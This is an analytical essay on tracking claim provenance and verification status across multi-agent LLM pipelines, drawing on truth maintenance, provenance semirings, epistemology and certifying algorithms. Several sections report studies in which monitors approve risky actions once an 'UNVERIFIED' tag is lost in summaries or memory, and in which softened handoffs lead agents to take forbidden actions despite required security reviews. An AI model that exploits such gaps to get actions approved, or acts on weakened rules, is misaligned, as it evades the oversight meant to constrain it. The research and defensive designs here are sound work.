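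*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if documents were up to date with the help of a registry. The models did no better than a simple lookup in the same registry, even after the researchers removed half of its links. They recovered some of the missing links by reading the texts, but lost about as many correct catches elsewhere. The test used only 14 clauses, and most questions an investor might ask can't be looked up in a registry.

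Taken strictly, the definition of warrant would rule out most useful research, including nearly every sentence in a market survey, because it allows only validated rules to lead from observations to claims. No validated rule establishes that a gain on a warehouse sale will not recur, so an analyst or model that concludes this is using judgment. The three classes are more useful as labels showing a reader that a figure came from the accounts and an interpretation came from a model.

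### What happens when the word "unverified" disappears

Labels help only if they survive. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured what happens when a label drops out by accident and everything else stays the same. The claim in these tests is "this action is authorized", and the reader is a monitor, a model that approves or refuses what an agent proposes to do. Hu wrote 40 actions that are acceptable with real authorization and risky without it, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, and 16 harmless ones for comparison. Each action came with one of four notes:

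- no claim about authorization
- "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized"
- "this action is authorized"
- "VERIFIED: this action is authorized"

The table shows how often six of the 11 monitors approved the risky actions, in percent. For the first four, which are openly available models, the figure is the average probability the model assigned to approving them.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
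|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 | 93.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

When the marking disappeared, Llama-3.1-8B approved 60% of the risky actions instead of 5%, and Qwen2.5-14B approved 98% instead of 9%. The last two columns are almost the same, so a monitor treats a bare claim as if it had been verified. Only five of the 11 monitors clearly responded to the marking, and a label cannot protect a monitor that ignores it. Mistral-7B approved every action that came with a claim of authorization, and Qwen2.5-3B went from approving 4% with no claim to 99% with a claim marked unverified.

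The bare note omits both the word "UNVERIFIED" and the fact that the claim came from the planner. Hu tested these separately. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions when the claim was labeled "requester-reported", against 16% when it was labeled "UNVERIFIED". For that model, naming the source of a claim was no substitute for saying that it was unchecked. The word's effect also depends on the case. On two outside collections of harmful requests and unsafe actions, removing only the word raised average approval from 22.5% to 29.8% and from 62.9% to 73.5%. These requests are often objectionable whoever authorizes them, so the note matters less.

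Hu tested how often ordinary handoffs drop a claim's unverified status. Five models summarized claims marked as unverified, and five compressed them into notes for long-term memory. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then judged whether the status was still clear. The summaries lost it entirely in 10% to 13% of cases, or 17% counting those that only weakened it. Most of these losses came from the smallest model. The memory notes lost it in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.

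Hu then combined the steps in a chain. One agent proposed an action with an unverified claim, a second summarized the proposal, a third compressed the summary into a memory note, and a monitor decided whether to approve the action. When the claim was still marked "UNVERIFIED", three monitors approved between 0% and 5% of the risky actions. At the end of the chain, they approved between 57% and 81%. Refusals of harmless actions also fell, from between 47% and 100% to zero. The monitors had not been judging well with the marking either, because it made them refuse more of everything.

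A more faithful summarizer did not solve the problem. When Hu replaced the summarizing model with one that preserved wording about the status in 98% of cases instead of 59%, approval of risky actions fell by only about 10 points on the two monitors tested, to 48% and 43%. Hu explains that the caveat survived but came after the claim it qualified, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available," so a reader treats it as an afterthought. In a separate test, where a monitor read the better model's summaries directly, approval rose by only 6 points. Much of the problem in the full chain therefore probably arises in the memory step after summarization, where a better summarizer cannot prevent it.

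Nine of the 11 models Hu tested are small, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini is several generations old. The results are therefore weak evidence of how large these effects are in the strongest models of late 2026.

### Stored memories and softened rules

Evidence for larger models comes from agents that keep memories between tasks by periodically condensing their conversations into short notes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies this step as a point where a research agent can turn a hedged finding into an unhedged one, with no check to catch it. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states something directly, such as living in Seattle. In the other, the same statement comes from a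 source the user never endorsed, such as a third party's report. A later task, such as updating the user's profile, is allowed only in the first case. If both conversations leave the same note, "The user lives in Seattle", the agent cannot tell which case it is in. Zhan and colleagues call this authority collapse.

They combined the seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from widely used products. Collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and in the remaining one the model stored none of the unendorsed statements. Averaged over all combinations, the models left out 74% of the unendorsed statements, stored 8.2% with the proper limits on their use, and stored 17.8% with too much authority. About two thirds of the unendorsed statements they stored had therefore lost those limits.

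The researchers also gave each model a finished note and a task. When the note omitted its source, the models carried out 50.3% of the forbidden actions and 49.4% of the permitted ones. When the note described its source in words, they carried out 40.5% of the forbidden actions and 53.6% of the permitted ones. Even large recent models make limited use of a caveat written in prose.

Authority in this sense differs from truth. A calendar can reliably show that Tuesday is free without giving the agent permission to book it. Similarly, the 63 in the margin example supports the claim that the reported profit was 63, but not yet the claim that the business earns more than it did.

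Rules can lose their force in the same way. Compaction often deletes instructions, but a handoff can also keep a rule and stop presenting it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary for a vendor that nobody may send before a security review. One agent correctly reports that the approval is missing, but the handoff describes the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent notes that the approval is missing and still asks to send the summary.

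In the main experiment, one model identified such an obstacle, another wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action based on the handoff without seeing the full policy. When the handoff passed the obstacle on directly, no agent took a forbidden action. Leaving the next agent to sort out the approval disabled 76.7% of the obstacles and led to forbidden actions in 60.8% of cases. Repeated summarizing disabled 97.2% and led to forbidden actions in 31.9%.

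These rates don't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers designed the handoffs to put pressure on the acting agent through deadlines, apparent consensus and misleading precedents. They also told the agent to trust the handoff and to treat caveats as no obstacle. The rates also varied widely between models. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro weakened 70.4% of the obstacles, while GPT-5.4 weakened 2.9% in a smaller follow-up.

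Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and restored four pieces of information: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The share of agents that recognized the obstacle rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, restoring only the statement that approval was missing left forbidden actions at 73.4%, whereas restoring only the instruction to stop eliminated them.

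Another approach was to leave the handoffs unchanged and tell the acting agent to check for authorization. This reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs still misrepresented the rule. Anyone who judged the system by its actions would conclude that its records were accurate, and the next agent to rely on those records might not be told to check for authorization.

### Why the next agent cannot work out the doubt for itself

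Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that when a handoff omits the doubt about a claim, the receiving agent cannot make up for the loss by estimating how shaky the claim is. Suppose an agent has to choose among three search queries, q₁, q₂ and q₃. In one situation it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, so the choice is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.33 bits. In another it gives them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, which is close to a three-way tie, with an entropy of 1.58 bits out of a maximum of 1.585. The agent sends q₁ in both situations because it is the most probable, so the search tool receives exactly the same text.

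Write π₁ and π₂ for the two sets of probabilities, Φ for the step that picks the most probable query, and g for any method of estimating uncertainty from what the agent sent. Then

Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂), so g(Φ(π₁)) = g(Φ(π₂))

A method that uses only the message must give the same estimate in both situations, so the estimate is wrong in at least one of them. The next agent then tends to trust a valid query or a fluent answer more than the choice behind it deserves, because the output looks finished. Shi and colleagues call this "confidence laundering".

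The argument applies only to an agent that sees nothing but the message. If the original question and sources still exist, the agent can repeat the step several times and see whether the answer changes. Shi and colleagues measured uncertainty this way, with 20 runs per question. Repeating the step takes a lot of compute, and it is impossible once the inputs are gone.

It takes less work to send some sign of the doubt along with the answer. Shi and colleagues had Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answer questions using web search, and tested how well a second program could distinguish questions where the model's answers varied from those where they were stable. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.618 from the answer alone, 0.667 with a numerical uncertainty score, 0.785 with a description of the uncertainty in words, and 0.874 with data from the model's internal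 state. Shi and colleagues recommend using the internal state, but developers who use commercial models through an online service generally have no access to it. A description in words is available for almost any model and gave much of the same improvement. All of these signals indicate only whether the model's answers vary, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would look certain.

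### Carrying the status with the claim

Hu tried several ways of stating the verification status more firmly, with mixed results. An instruction to accept only verified authorization solved the problem for two monitors, made a third more vulnerable, and led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many legitimate, verified requests. Adding an "UNVERIFIED" tag to the end of notes that had lost their status reduced approval by 15 to 27 percentage points, but it remained between 41% and 69%. Hu also put the status into a separate field of a structured record and had a model summarize the record. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the field in at least 85% of cases and the same information in prose in no more than 25%. Llama-3.1-8B preserved the field in 10% of cases and the prose in 100%, so a structured format does not reliably protect the status if a model is free to rewrite it.

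Other designs don't let the model set a claim's status. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a system in which each memory has text written by the model and separate fields for its source, trust level and history, which only the platform can change. Before a risky action, a fixed program reads the fields and ignores the text, so a model that writes "user-confirmed" into a memory doesn't affect the check. A claim never gets more authority than its least authoritative supporting source.

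*ClawMMU* (2026) applies a stricter version of this rule. It treats the model as a lowest-ranked source, because malicious text in a document can steer what the model writes. Every summary therefore starts at the lowest rank, and only the owner of the memory can promote it. If the owner later finds that a source was malicious and revokes it, everything derived from that source becomes invalid.

A rule of this kind can easily become too strict. Zhan and colleagues tested one that gave every memory the lowest label found anywhere in the conversation. Forbidden actions fell from 50.3% to 5.1%, but permitted ones also fell to 5.1%, so the agent was safer only because it rarely acted at all. When each claim had its own correct label, agents took 5.8% of the forbidden actions and 53.9% of the permitted ones. Most of the remaining errors came from GPT-5.4 mini, which still took 33.1% of the forbidden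 actions despite seeing the correct label. An agent can disregard a label, which is a reason to have a program enforce it.

Zhan and colleagues also tested a way to assign the labels. A model picked the message that best supported each memory, and a fixed rule turned the speaker's role into a label. User statements ranked highest, followed by assistant statements and then tool results. Forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while the rate of permitted actions hardly changed (39.7% before, 40.0% after). On the 70 cases set aside for testing, forbidden actions fell from ten to none, which is compatible with a true rate of around 4%.

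The benchmark scored these labels by the same rule about roles, so the result shows only that a model can identify where a memory came from. The rule doesn't suit research, because a firm's accounts, which reach the agent through a tool, would rank below the assistant's own guesses. A research system would need a ranking closer to Romanchuk and Bondar's, which places observers above generators.

Cao and Dou tested labels on factual claims in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (November 2026). They passed statements that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts through five agents in a row. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none received any evidence. The agents passed on plain text in the baseline, while in the alternative they passed on a record of the claim with its support status, source, evidence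 and history so far, which together make up its provenance.

| After five agents | Same model, text only | Same model, with record | Five models, text only | Five models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that kept their meaning | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Share of the text that was unsupported addition | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

The gains are large, but it isn't clear that the status information produced them. Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the record separately, and agents may simply copy a claim that arrives in a separate field. The models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), and the claims were short. How factual errors grow along a chain matters for deciding where to place checks.

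The record was less stable than the claims. In the chain of five different models, Mistral 7B returned a complete and correct record for only 64.6% of claims. The next model scored 99.93%, but Cao and Dou compared each agent's output only with what that agent had received, so at most 64.6% of claims can have kept an intact record through the whole chain. In the single-model chains, between 84.3% and 93.6% of records survived each stage, which would leave about 60% intact after five stages if the failures were independent. These losses occur because each agent writes the record out again, and a platform that stored the fields itself would avoid them.

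Cao and Dou state that their framework neither verifies claims nor blocks them. A label can also be wrong from the start, for example if the system lets a reviewing model write "validated" after reading four figures. Signed evidence can show which agent wrote a label, but not whether that agent checked anything.

With labels of this kind, the subagent in the margin report would have marked the 63 as unconfirmed. The 15% depends on the 63, so it would inherit the label, as would the claim that the business has become more profitable. The investor would then have a reason to ask about the 12.6. But the claim that the reported margin rose from 12% to 15% would also inherit the label, which would be misleading because nobody doubted that the accounts show a profit of 63. The label therefore has to specify what is unconfirmed, which is whether the profit includes a one-off gain. The system can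 pass the label on only if it has recorded that the 15% came from the 63.

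## Recording what each conclusion rests on

To apply the doubt about the 63 to every claim it affects, a system needs a record of which claims depend on which. This record can be short because it leaves out most of the agents' searches and reasoning. It holds the claims still in use, the observations behind them and the links between the two. Computer scientists developed ways to keep such records decades before language models existed.

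### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that runs alongside a problem solver and stores the reasons for the solver's conclusions. A claim is "in" if it currently has a valid reason and "out" if it does not. A typical reason consists of an in-list and an out-list, and it is valid when every claim on the in-list is in and every claim on the out-list is out.

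"The business has become more profitable" could have this reason:

- in-list: last year's margin was 12%; this year's margin was 15%
- out-list: this year's profit includes a one-off gain

The claim is in as long as nobody has established that there was a gain. If a subagent then finds a footnote about the sale of a warehouse, the statement on the out-list comes in, the reason fails, and the program takes the claim out. "The reported margin rose from 12% to 15%" has the same in-list but an empty out-list, so it stays in. The subagent can also record its suspicion on the out-list, where an investor can see what the conclusion assumes. A list of citations would not show this.

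When a claim is no longer accepted, the program re-examines every claim whose reason mentions it, then the claims that depend on those. It also requires each accepted claim to trace back to a starting point without circular support, so it accepts neither of two claims that are supported only by each other. A reviewing model's approval therefore adds no support if its only recorded basis is the claim it approves.

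Doyle's program works with one set of accepted claims at a time. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) instead stores, for each claim, every minimal set of assumptions that is enough to support it. These are the claim's support sets. Suppose C is "this year's margin was 15%", A is the revenue figure, B is the profit in the accounts, and D is the same profit in a stock-exchange filing. C follows from A and B, or from A and D, so its record is

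{A, B}, {A, D}

If somebody withdraws B, the set {A, D} still supports C, but withdrawing A breaks both sets and leaves C unsupported. The system can determine this without deriving C again, and *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this among the method's main advantages. The system also stores "nogoods", combinations of assumptions that lead to a contradiction, and discards any support set that contains one.

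### Support sets as algebra

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen's *Provenance Semirings* (2007) expresses the same idea as a formula for database results. Multiplication joins sources that a result needs together, and addition separates alternatives:

C = A × B + A × D = A × (B + D)

Setting each withdrawn source to 0 and each available source to 1 shows whether C survives a withdrawal. Without B, the formula gives 1 × (0 + 1) = 1, so C is still supported. Without A, it gives 0 × (1 + 1) = 0, so C is no longer supported. With every source available, it gives 2, the number of ways to derive C. Both ways use A, so the 2 does not count independent supports. This raises further problems when the evidence is divided among agents.

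The formula can also carry a verification status if multiplication is replaced with "the lower of" and addition with "the higher of". If A and D are verified but B is not, the derivation from A and B is unverified and the one from A and D is verified, so C is verified. A rule that always gives a claim the status of its weakest source would mark C as unverified, even though everything needed to establish it has been checked. However, these polynomials have no subtraction and cannot express "unless", so the exception about the one-off gain needs something like Doyle's out-list.

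Storing every support set quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a conclusion needs ten claims, and each has two alternative sources:

(a₁ + b₁) × (a₂ + b₂) × … × (a₁₀ + b₁₀)

Written this way, the record names 20 sources, two for each of ten claims. Listing every combination that supports the conclusion would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 support sets of ten sources each, and more than a million sets if there were 20 claims. It is better to store only the immediate reasons for each claim and work out the rest on request. A program can then check whether the conclusion is still supported after a withdrawal by making one pass through the links. Withdrawing any single source here leaves 512 complete support sets, and the conclusion loses its support only if one of the ten claims loses both its sources.

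### Keeping guesses out of the evidence

None of this determines what may serve as a starting point. If an agent enters its own guess as an observation, the program will treat everything built on it as well supported. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses this problem for statements an agent makes about itself or its user, such as "You asked me to share this publicly". It doesn't cover claims about a firm's profit, but the same rules could apply to them.

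Their design places each item in a provenance graph, with links to everything it came from, and gives it one of nine types. The types fall into three groups:

- **Grounded:** events that the system itself captured, and reports from an authenticated sender.
- **Derived:** fixed calculations, interpretations of memories, and recorded beliefs.
- **Unverified:** a model's background knowledge, unchecked search results, uncertain interpretations, and hypotheses.

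A new item never overwrites an old one, and it cannot enter the grounded group if any of its sources is unverified. A model's guess can become a hypothesis, but it stays out of the grounded group no matter how often agents retrieve and summarize it.

Before the agent sends a reply, a separate component splits it into claims and looks each one up. It labels each claim "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable", and flags evidence that is out of date, contradictory or closed to this reader. "Unavailable" means the claim depended on something the system has since lost or erased. The system keeps a marker in place of the missing item, so a reader can tell deleted support from support that never existed. When somebody revokes a source, a claim keeps its status if at least one complete set of its dependencies contains nothing revoked, as with {A, D} above.

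He and Yu tested the rules on 24 cases. Of 19 statements that the agent should not have made without qualification, the program blocked 17 and qualified the other two. It also passed all five legitimate statements, including one that had lost one of its three sources. A simpler rule that checked only source labels let through 18 of the 19. But He and Yu wrote the cases by hand and sorted them into typed claims beforehand, and the test program did not implement the full search through the graph. The test therefore confirms that the rules work as intended, but not that a model can sort real text into the right types.

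### Renewing or withdrawing a claim

*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with claims about a team's work, such as "this part is finished and accepted". Its system keeps one graph of what the agents did and another of the work still owed, and links each change in the work to the actions and evidence behind it. If somebody revokes or replaces a piece of evidence, it can no longer support an active claim. The claim then loses its active status unless an agent supplies new evidence or repairs the claim.

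The procedure has four steps:

1. An agent proposes a change, such as marking a subtask as accepted.
2. The auditing program checks whether current evidence supports the change. If not, it records the attempt and leaves the status as it was.
3. If existing work has lost its support, the program fixes a list of the affected items and sends a diagnosis to the agent authorized to repair them.
4. The program accepts a repair only if the evidence supports it and the items on the list score at least as well as before. An item that the agent merely deleted counts as unsupported.

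The last condition prevents an agent from making the record look better by removing a difficult claim.

In tests, teams of three agents worked on small structured tasks with faults such as missing evidence and badly assigned work. When a language model chose the actions, an average of 66.7% of the required work was correct with auditing, compared with 35.6% when the system only observed. The model had only 0.5 billion parameters and picked from lists of ready-made actions, so these results are weak evidence about research agents.

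In another test, which is more informative for a reviewer, the team made the component that validates evidence accept wrong results 65% of the time. The system's own quality score fell only from 0.818 to 0.812, while task performance fell from 1.000 to 0.704. Every claim still had its evidence attached and every rule was satisfied, but some of the evidence was wrong.

### Extracting links from a conversation

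Agents mostly exchange ordinary text, which must be turned into claims and links. In *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model called the Interpreter does this. It identifies the claims in each message and assigns the message one or more of eight operations: observe, hypothesize, support, undermine, revise, resolve, ask a question, or introduce a possibility nobody had considered. A program then updates a map of what each claim rests on and whether it still stands.

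In one of their scenarios, three engineers investigate failed logins and suspect an overloaded data store. One notices that the error messages read "token expired", whereas an overloaded store would have produced a different error. The program marks the suspicion as weakened, then as abandoned when she rejects it outright. It also keeps the observation that counted against the suspicion. Someone who later asks why the team dropped that explanation can find the answer without the transcript.

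To check a new statement, the program starts at the statement's entry in the map and follows the links to every claim it rests on. The statement is "grounded" only if all of those claims are still accepted. When a claim is withdrawn, the program follows the links in the other direction to find the statements that depend on it.

This definition does not separate alternative sets of support for the same conclusion. The map would list A, B and D together as the supports of C, so withdrawing B would make C ungrounded even though A and D are enough. Each piece of corroborating evidence even makes a claim more likely to become ungrounded, because it is one more entry that can fail. The method therefore tends to raise false alarms, which are tolerable if a person reviews them but would be harmful in a system that deletes whatever it flags.

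He and colleagues tested the method on long lists of facts in which later entries replaced 35% to 40% of the earlier ones. On questions that required combining several facts, five models answered 4% to 13% correctly with passages from an ordinary text search and 64% to 74% correctly with the map. The map helped less in long open-ended conversations. When someone had revised a relevant premise, the average score was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with ordinary search. When every premise still stood, the average was 0.347 with the map and 0.353 with ordinary search.

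When given the correct links, the program followed them all the way down and identified exactly the affected steps in all 64 scenarios. A version that looked only one step ahead did so in 13. GPT-4o did so in 61 when it read the whole file of about 51,000 tokens, but the program takes less than a microsecond and always gives the same answer.

Smaller models are much worse at suspending actions whose premises have failed. In *NAQD Env*, Abouzahra (2026) gave three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters a list of planned actions, the premises each one depended on, and news that some premises had failed. The models suspended at most 6% of the actions they should have. There is little reason to use a model for this step once the links exist.

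### Missing and wrong links

Deciding who should write the links is harder. A program that divides 63 by 420 can record both inputs automatically. When a model reads ten documents and writes a conclusion, the platform can log all ten. But *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log of inputs does not show which were necessary, which were sufficient, and which played no part. Either the model that drew the conclusion has to state what it relied on, or another model has to infer it.

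There is little evidence that models do this well. In *Grounded Continuation*, GPT-4o registered 4,355 of 4,361 edits that removed a relevant premise, but the edits were explicit. In the conversation about failed logins, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, labeled at most 63% of the messages entirely correctly, and 30% of the four messages at the main turning points. These tests mostly measure whether a model notices that something has changed, which is easier than naming the premises behind an argument. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the links from their benchmark's annotations and described deriving them from text as an unsolved problem.

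Kumar and colleagues measured how bad links affect their system, which keeps support sets for the claims in a research paper and blocks statements whose support has failed. They damaged the links in artificial examples, withdrew some evidence, and counted the invalid statements that the system still allowed into the paper. The middle column shows how the damage could affect a claim that needs both A and B.

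| Damage to the record | Possible result for {A, B} | Invalid statements still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of links missing | {B} | 17.2% |
| 10% of links missing | {B} | 24.2% |
| All joint requirements recorded as alternatives | {A}, {B} | 57.1% |
| 10% false links added | {A, B}, {E} | 23.4% |
| 30% false links added | {A, B}, {E} | 61.2% |

Small gaps have large effects because a conclusion usually depends on several links. If each link has a 5% chance of being missing, a conclusion that needs four links has a 19% chance of lacking at least one. False links also do harm, because they record alternative support that a claim never had. The exact percentages depend on the mix of examples, which Kumar and colleagues describe as arbitrary.

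If a dependency is never recorded, nothing in the record shows that it is missing. In a related test, the system reported no invalid statements, no matter how many dependencies the team had failed to register. Wrongly flagging a supported claim is easier to notice, because a useful claim disappears and somebody asks why. In the same set of experiments, a method that flagged everything that depended, directly or indirectly, on a failed source wrongly flagged 30.3% of the claims that other evidence still fully supported.

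A reviewer therefore has to test the links against something outside the record. The reviewer can give a fresh model or an analyst only the recorded support and ask whether the claim follows. If it doesn't, a link is probably missing. The reviewer can also remove one source at a time. If the claim still follows without a source marked as necessary, either the link is wrong or there is an unrecorded alternative. Both checks can mislead when the model already knows the claim from its training. Neither will find contrary evidence that an agent read and left out, so the reviewer also has to compare the record with the platform's log to see what the agents opened but never cited. In the margin example, even this comparison would reveal the subagent's doubt only if the log included its notes.

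When new information arrives, somebody also has to notice which old claims it affects. In *TRACE* (2026), a scanner proposes a broad list of claims that a new observation might invalidate, and a verifier compares each claim with the original observations before the system drops any. For example, a change of destination may invalidate a recommendation for the old destination, but a conversation about train travel does not invalidate an existing itinerary. The verifier can make this comparison only if the original observations still exist.

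It is not yet clear how much this improves an agent's answers. When Wang and colleagues stopped their system from passing a change on to dependent memories, it made 11 errors on 300 questions instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance. Each case had only six old memories, and the model usually saw the new evidence directly, so it could often work out the consequences without that step. Keeping old memories had a clearer benefit. A system that rewrote them to fit new facts answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, while the full system, which kept them and marked them as superseded, answered all the questions correctly.

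### Whether a conclusion can outlive its grounds

These systems are built on the assumption that a claim should no longer be accepted when its recorded support is gone. Philosophers disagree about whether the same rule is right for people, who have forgotten their reasons for most of what they believe.

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman uses the name "foundations theory" for the strict position that you should give up a belief if you can no longer connect it to an adequate reason. He objects that people would then have to abandon nearly everything they know, because they do not keep track of their reasons. He thinks they are right not to, since a limited mind should avoid clutter. In his view, you may keep a belief until you have a positive reason to think its grounds were bad.

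Harman gives the example of Karen, a student who receives aptitude test results showing a talent for science and music but little for history and philosophy. She later learns that the results were somebody else's. If she has forgotten that her opinion of herself came from that test, Harman's principle allows her to keep it. A defender of the foundations theory would call this a mistake, because her only evidence was about another person.

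In *Content Preservation* (1993), Tyler Burge considers someone working through a long proof who relies on earlier steps without rehearsing them. He argues that memory preserves each earlier result, along with whatever entitlement the person had to it, rather than adding a new premise such as "I remember proving this". A person can therefore remain entitled to a belief after forgetting the grounds for it, but remembering a belief does not supply grounds it never had. Burge extends a similar idea to testimony, arguing that people may accept what others present as true unless they have reason not to.

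Alvin Goldman uses forgotten evidence to argue against internalism, the view that justification depends only on what a person can now access in their own mind. In an example from *Internalism Exposed* (1999), Sally reads in the science section of the New York Times that broccoli is healthy, and later forgets where she read it. Goldman holds that her belief is still justified, but that it would not be if she had read it in an unreliable tabloid and forgotten the source, even though her present state of mind could be the same. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman reply in *Internalism Defended* (2001) that Sally has present evidence in both cases, such as her general knowledge that her memory is reliable, and that this evidence can justify her belief even if she got it from the tabloid.

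Suppose a system has stored "The business has become more profitable" and deleted all the grounds for it. Under the foundations theory, the system should treat the claim as unsupported until somebody finds new grounds. Under Harman's view, it may keep the claim until there is reason to think the grounds were bad. But if the firm corrects its accounts, the system is in Karen's position, because the correction bears directly on the claim and the system has no record connecting the two. Harman's argument from clutter is also weaker for a computer. It supports removing the reasons from the context window, where they cost money and can lower accuracy, but not deleting them from disk.

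On Burge's view, the claim stays justified if the original work was good and storage preserved the result. Copying a claim word for word might preserve it, but a model's summary often will not, given how many summary entries in Min and Chen's failed runs had no basis in earlier tool results. Goldman's view implies that two systems can store the same sentence, justified in one because it came from audited accounts and unjustified in the other because it came from a content farm. An investor who sees only the sentence cannot tell which system produced it. Conee and Feldman would look at what the investor has now, such as the system's general record of accuracy. That record may justify some trust, but it doesn't help identify the particular claims that are wrong.

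The investor has to find out whether this conclusion is justified, and whether it still is after a correction. Answering either question requires a record, so a system built for review should store the grounds for each conclusion, as the foundations theory requires. Harman, Burge and Goldman all give good reasons to think that a conclusion can remain justified after its grounds are forgotten, but the system needs the record whichever theory is right about people.

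### What to keep and what to delete

A workable rule is to delete a piece of text only if no later discovery about it could change the status of a claim that remains in use. For each such claim, the operator should keep:

- its exact wording and verification status;
- its immediate reasons, with joint requirements separated from alternatives;
- the observations at the end of the chain, in their original form, with a saved copy if the source may change;
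- any calculation or judgment that connects them;
- known exceptions and contrary evidence, including doubts that nobody has resolved.

The system can discard drafts, duplicate results, plans and most failed attempts, but it must keep the record of a search that found nothing if the report claims that there was nothing to find. It should mark outdated claims as superseded instead of rewriting them, and leave a marker wherever it has to erase an observation. Protecting the record against later alteration is a separate task, which tamper-evident logs handle.

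The system can sometimes delete intermediate claims too. If E rests on C and F, and C has the support sets {A, B} and {A, D}, the system can delete C and record E as resting on {A, B, F} or {A, D, F}. This is safe if C was a calculation that anyone can repeat, but if C was a judgment, deleting it would hide the step that a reviewer most needs to examine.

For the margin report, the operator would keep four figures with copies of the relevant pages, two divisions, the claims drawn from them, and one open exception: "this year's profit may include a one-off gain of 12.6; unconfirmed". This record fits on one page, and the operator can delete the rest of the subagents' working text.

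## Checking a result by a certificate instead of its history

The record behind the margin report has to include an open doubt, because settling that doubt could overturn the conclusion. Some other conclusions can be checked without any record of the work. Suppose a team of agents reports that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers, even if the agents tried thousands of other factors, misread one another's messages or guessed.

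In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how somebody arrives at an idea (the context of discovery) from what shows the idea to be right (the context of justification). The distinction works best for deduction, because a claim that follows from a set of premises still follows after somebody adds more. A valid proof therefore stays valid whatever the agents left out.

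Conclusions from observations lack this protection, as the note about the 12.6 showed. The way an agent found a result can also change how strong the evidence is. If an agent tests 20 worthless trading rules, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A report on the rule that passed is misleading unless it mentions the other 19, so its reader needs the history.

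### Answers that come with their own proof

A certificate is extra data, delivered with a result, that lets a simple program called a checker confirm a stated property of the result without repeating the work. McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer set out the general theory in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011). Mehlhorn and Näher were motivated by an error in their own software, which had declared that a network could not be drawn without crossing lines. A user sent them the network with a drawing of it that had no crossings.

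An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an answer y. A certifying algorithm also returns a certificate w, and the checker evaluates a condition W(x, y, w) that must meet three requirements:

- Whenever W(x, y, w) holds, y is a correct answer for x.
- A simple program can evaluate W quickly.
- It is easy to understand why W guarantees a correct answer.

Suppose a buyer wants to divide six suppliers into two groups so that no two competitors are in the same group. In mathematical terms, the suppliers are the points of a graph, each competing pair is an edge, and the graph is bipartite if such a division exists. If one does, the division itself (a "two-colouring") is the certificate, and the checker confirms that every competing pair is split.

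When the answer is no, the certificate is an odd cycle. For example, suppose A competes with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, and E with A. If A goes into group 1, B must go into group 2, C into 1, D into 2, and E into 1. But E competes with A, which is also in group 1. The checker only has to confirm that these five pairs are in the input, that the chain returns to its start, and that its length is odd. It can ignore the sixth supplier and all the other pairs.

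Certificates are particularly valuable for negative answers like this one. Without the cycle, the buyer could accept "No division exists" only by trusting that the search had covered every division. Six suppliers allow only 32 divisions, but 60 suppliers allow more than 10¹⁷, and a short cycle can still rule out all of them.

A certificate applies to one answer and does not show that the program works in general. If a faulty program returns a wrong answer, no valid certificate for it exists, so the buyer knows to reject it but still has no division.

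George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how a computer can use certificates to run software from strangers safely. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only certain parts of memory. A supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's software works out a formula whose truth guarantees that the program is safe, using the program itself rather than the supplier's account of what the proof shows. It then checks that the proof establishes this exact formula. If somebody alters the program on the way, the formula changes too, and the old proof passes only if the altered program is also safe.

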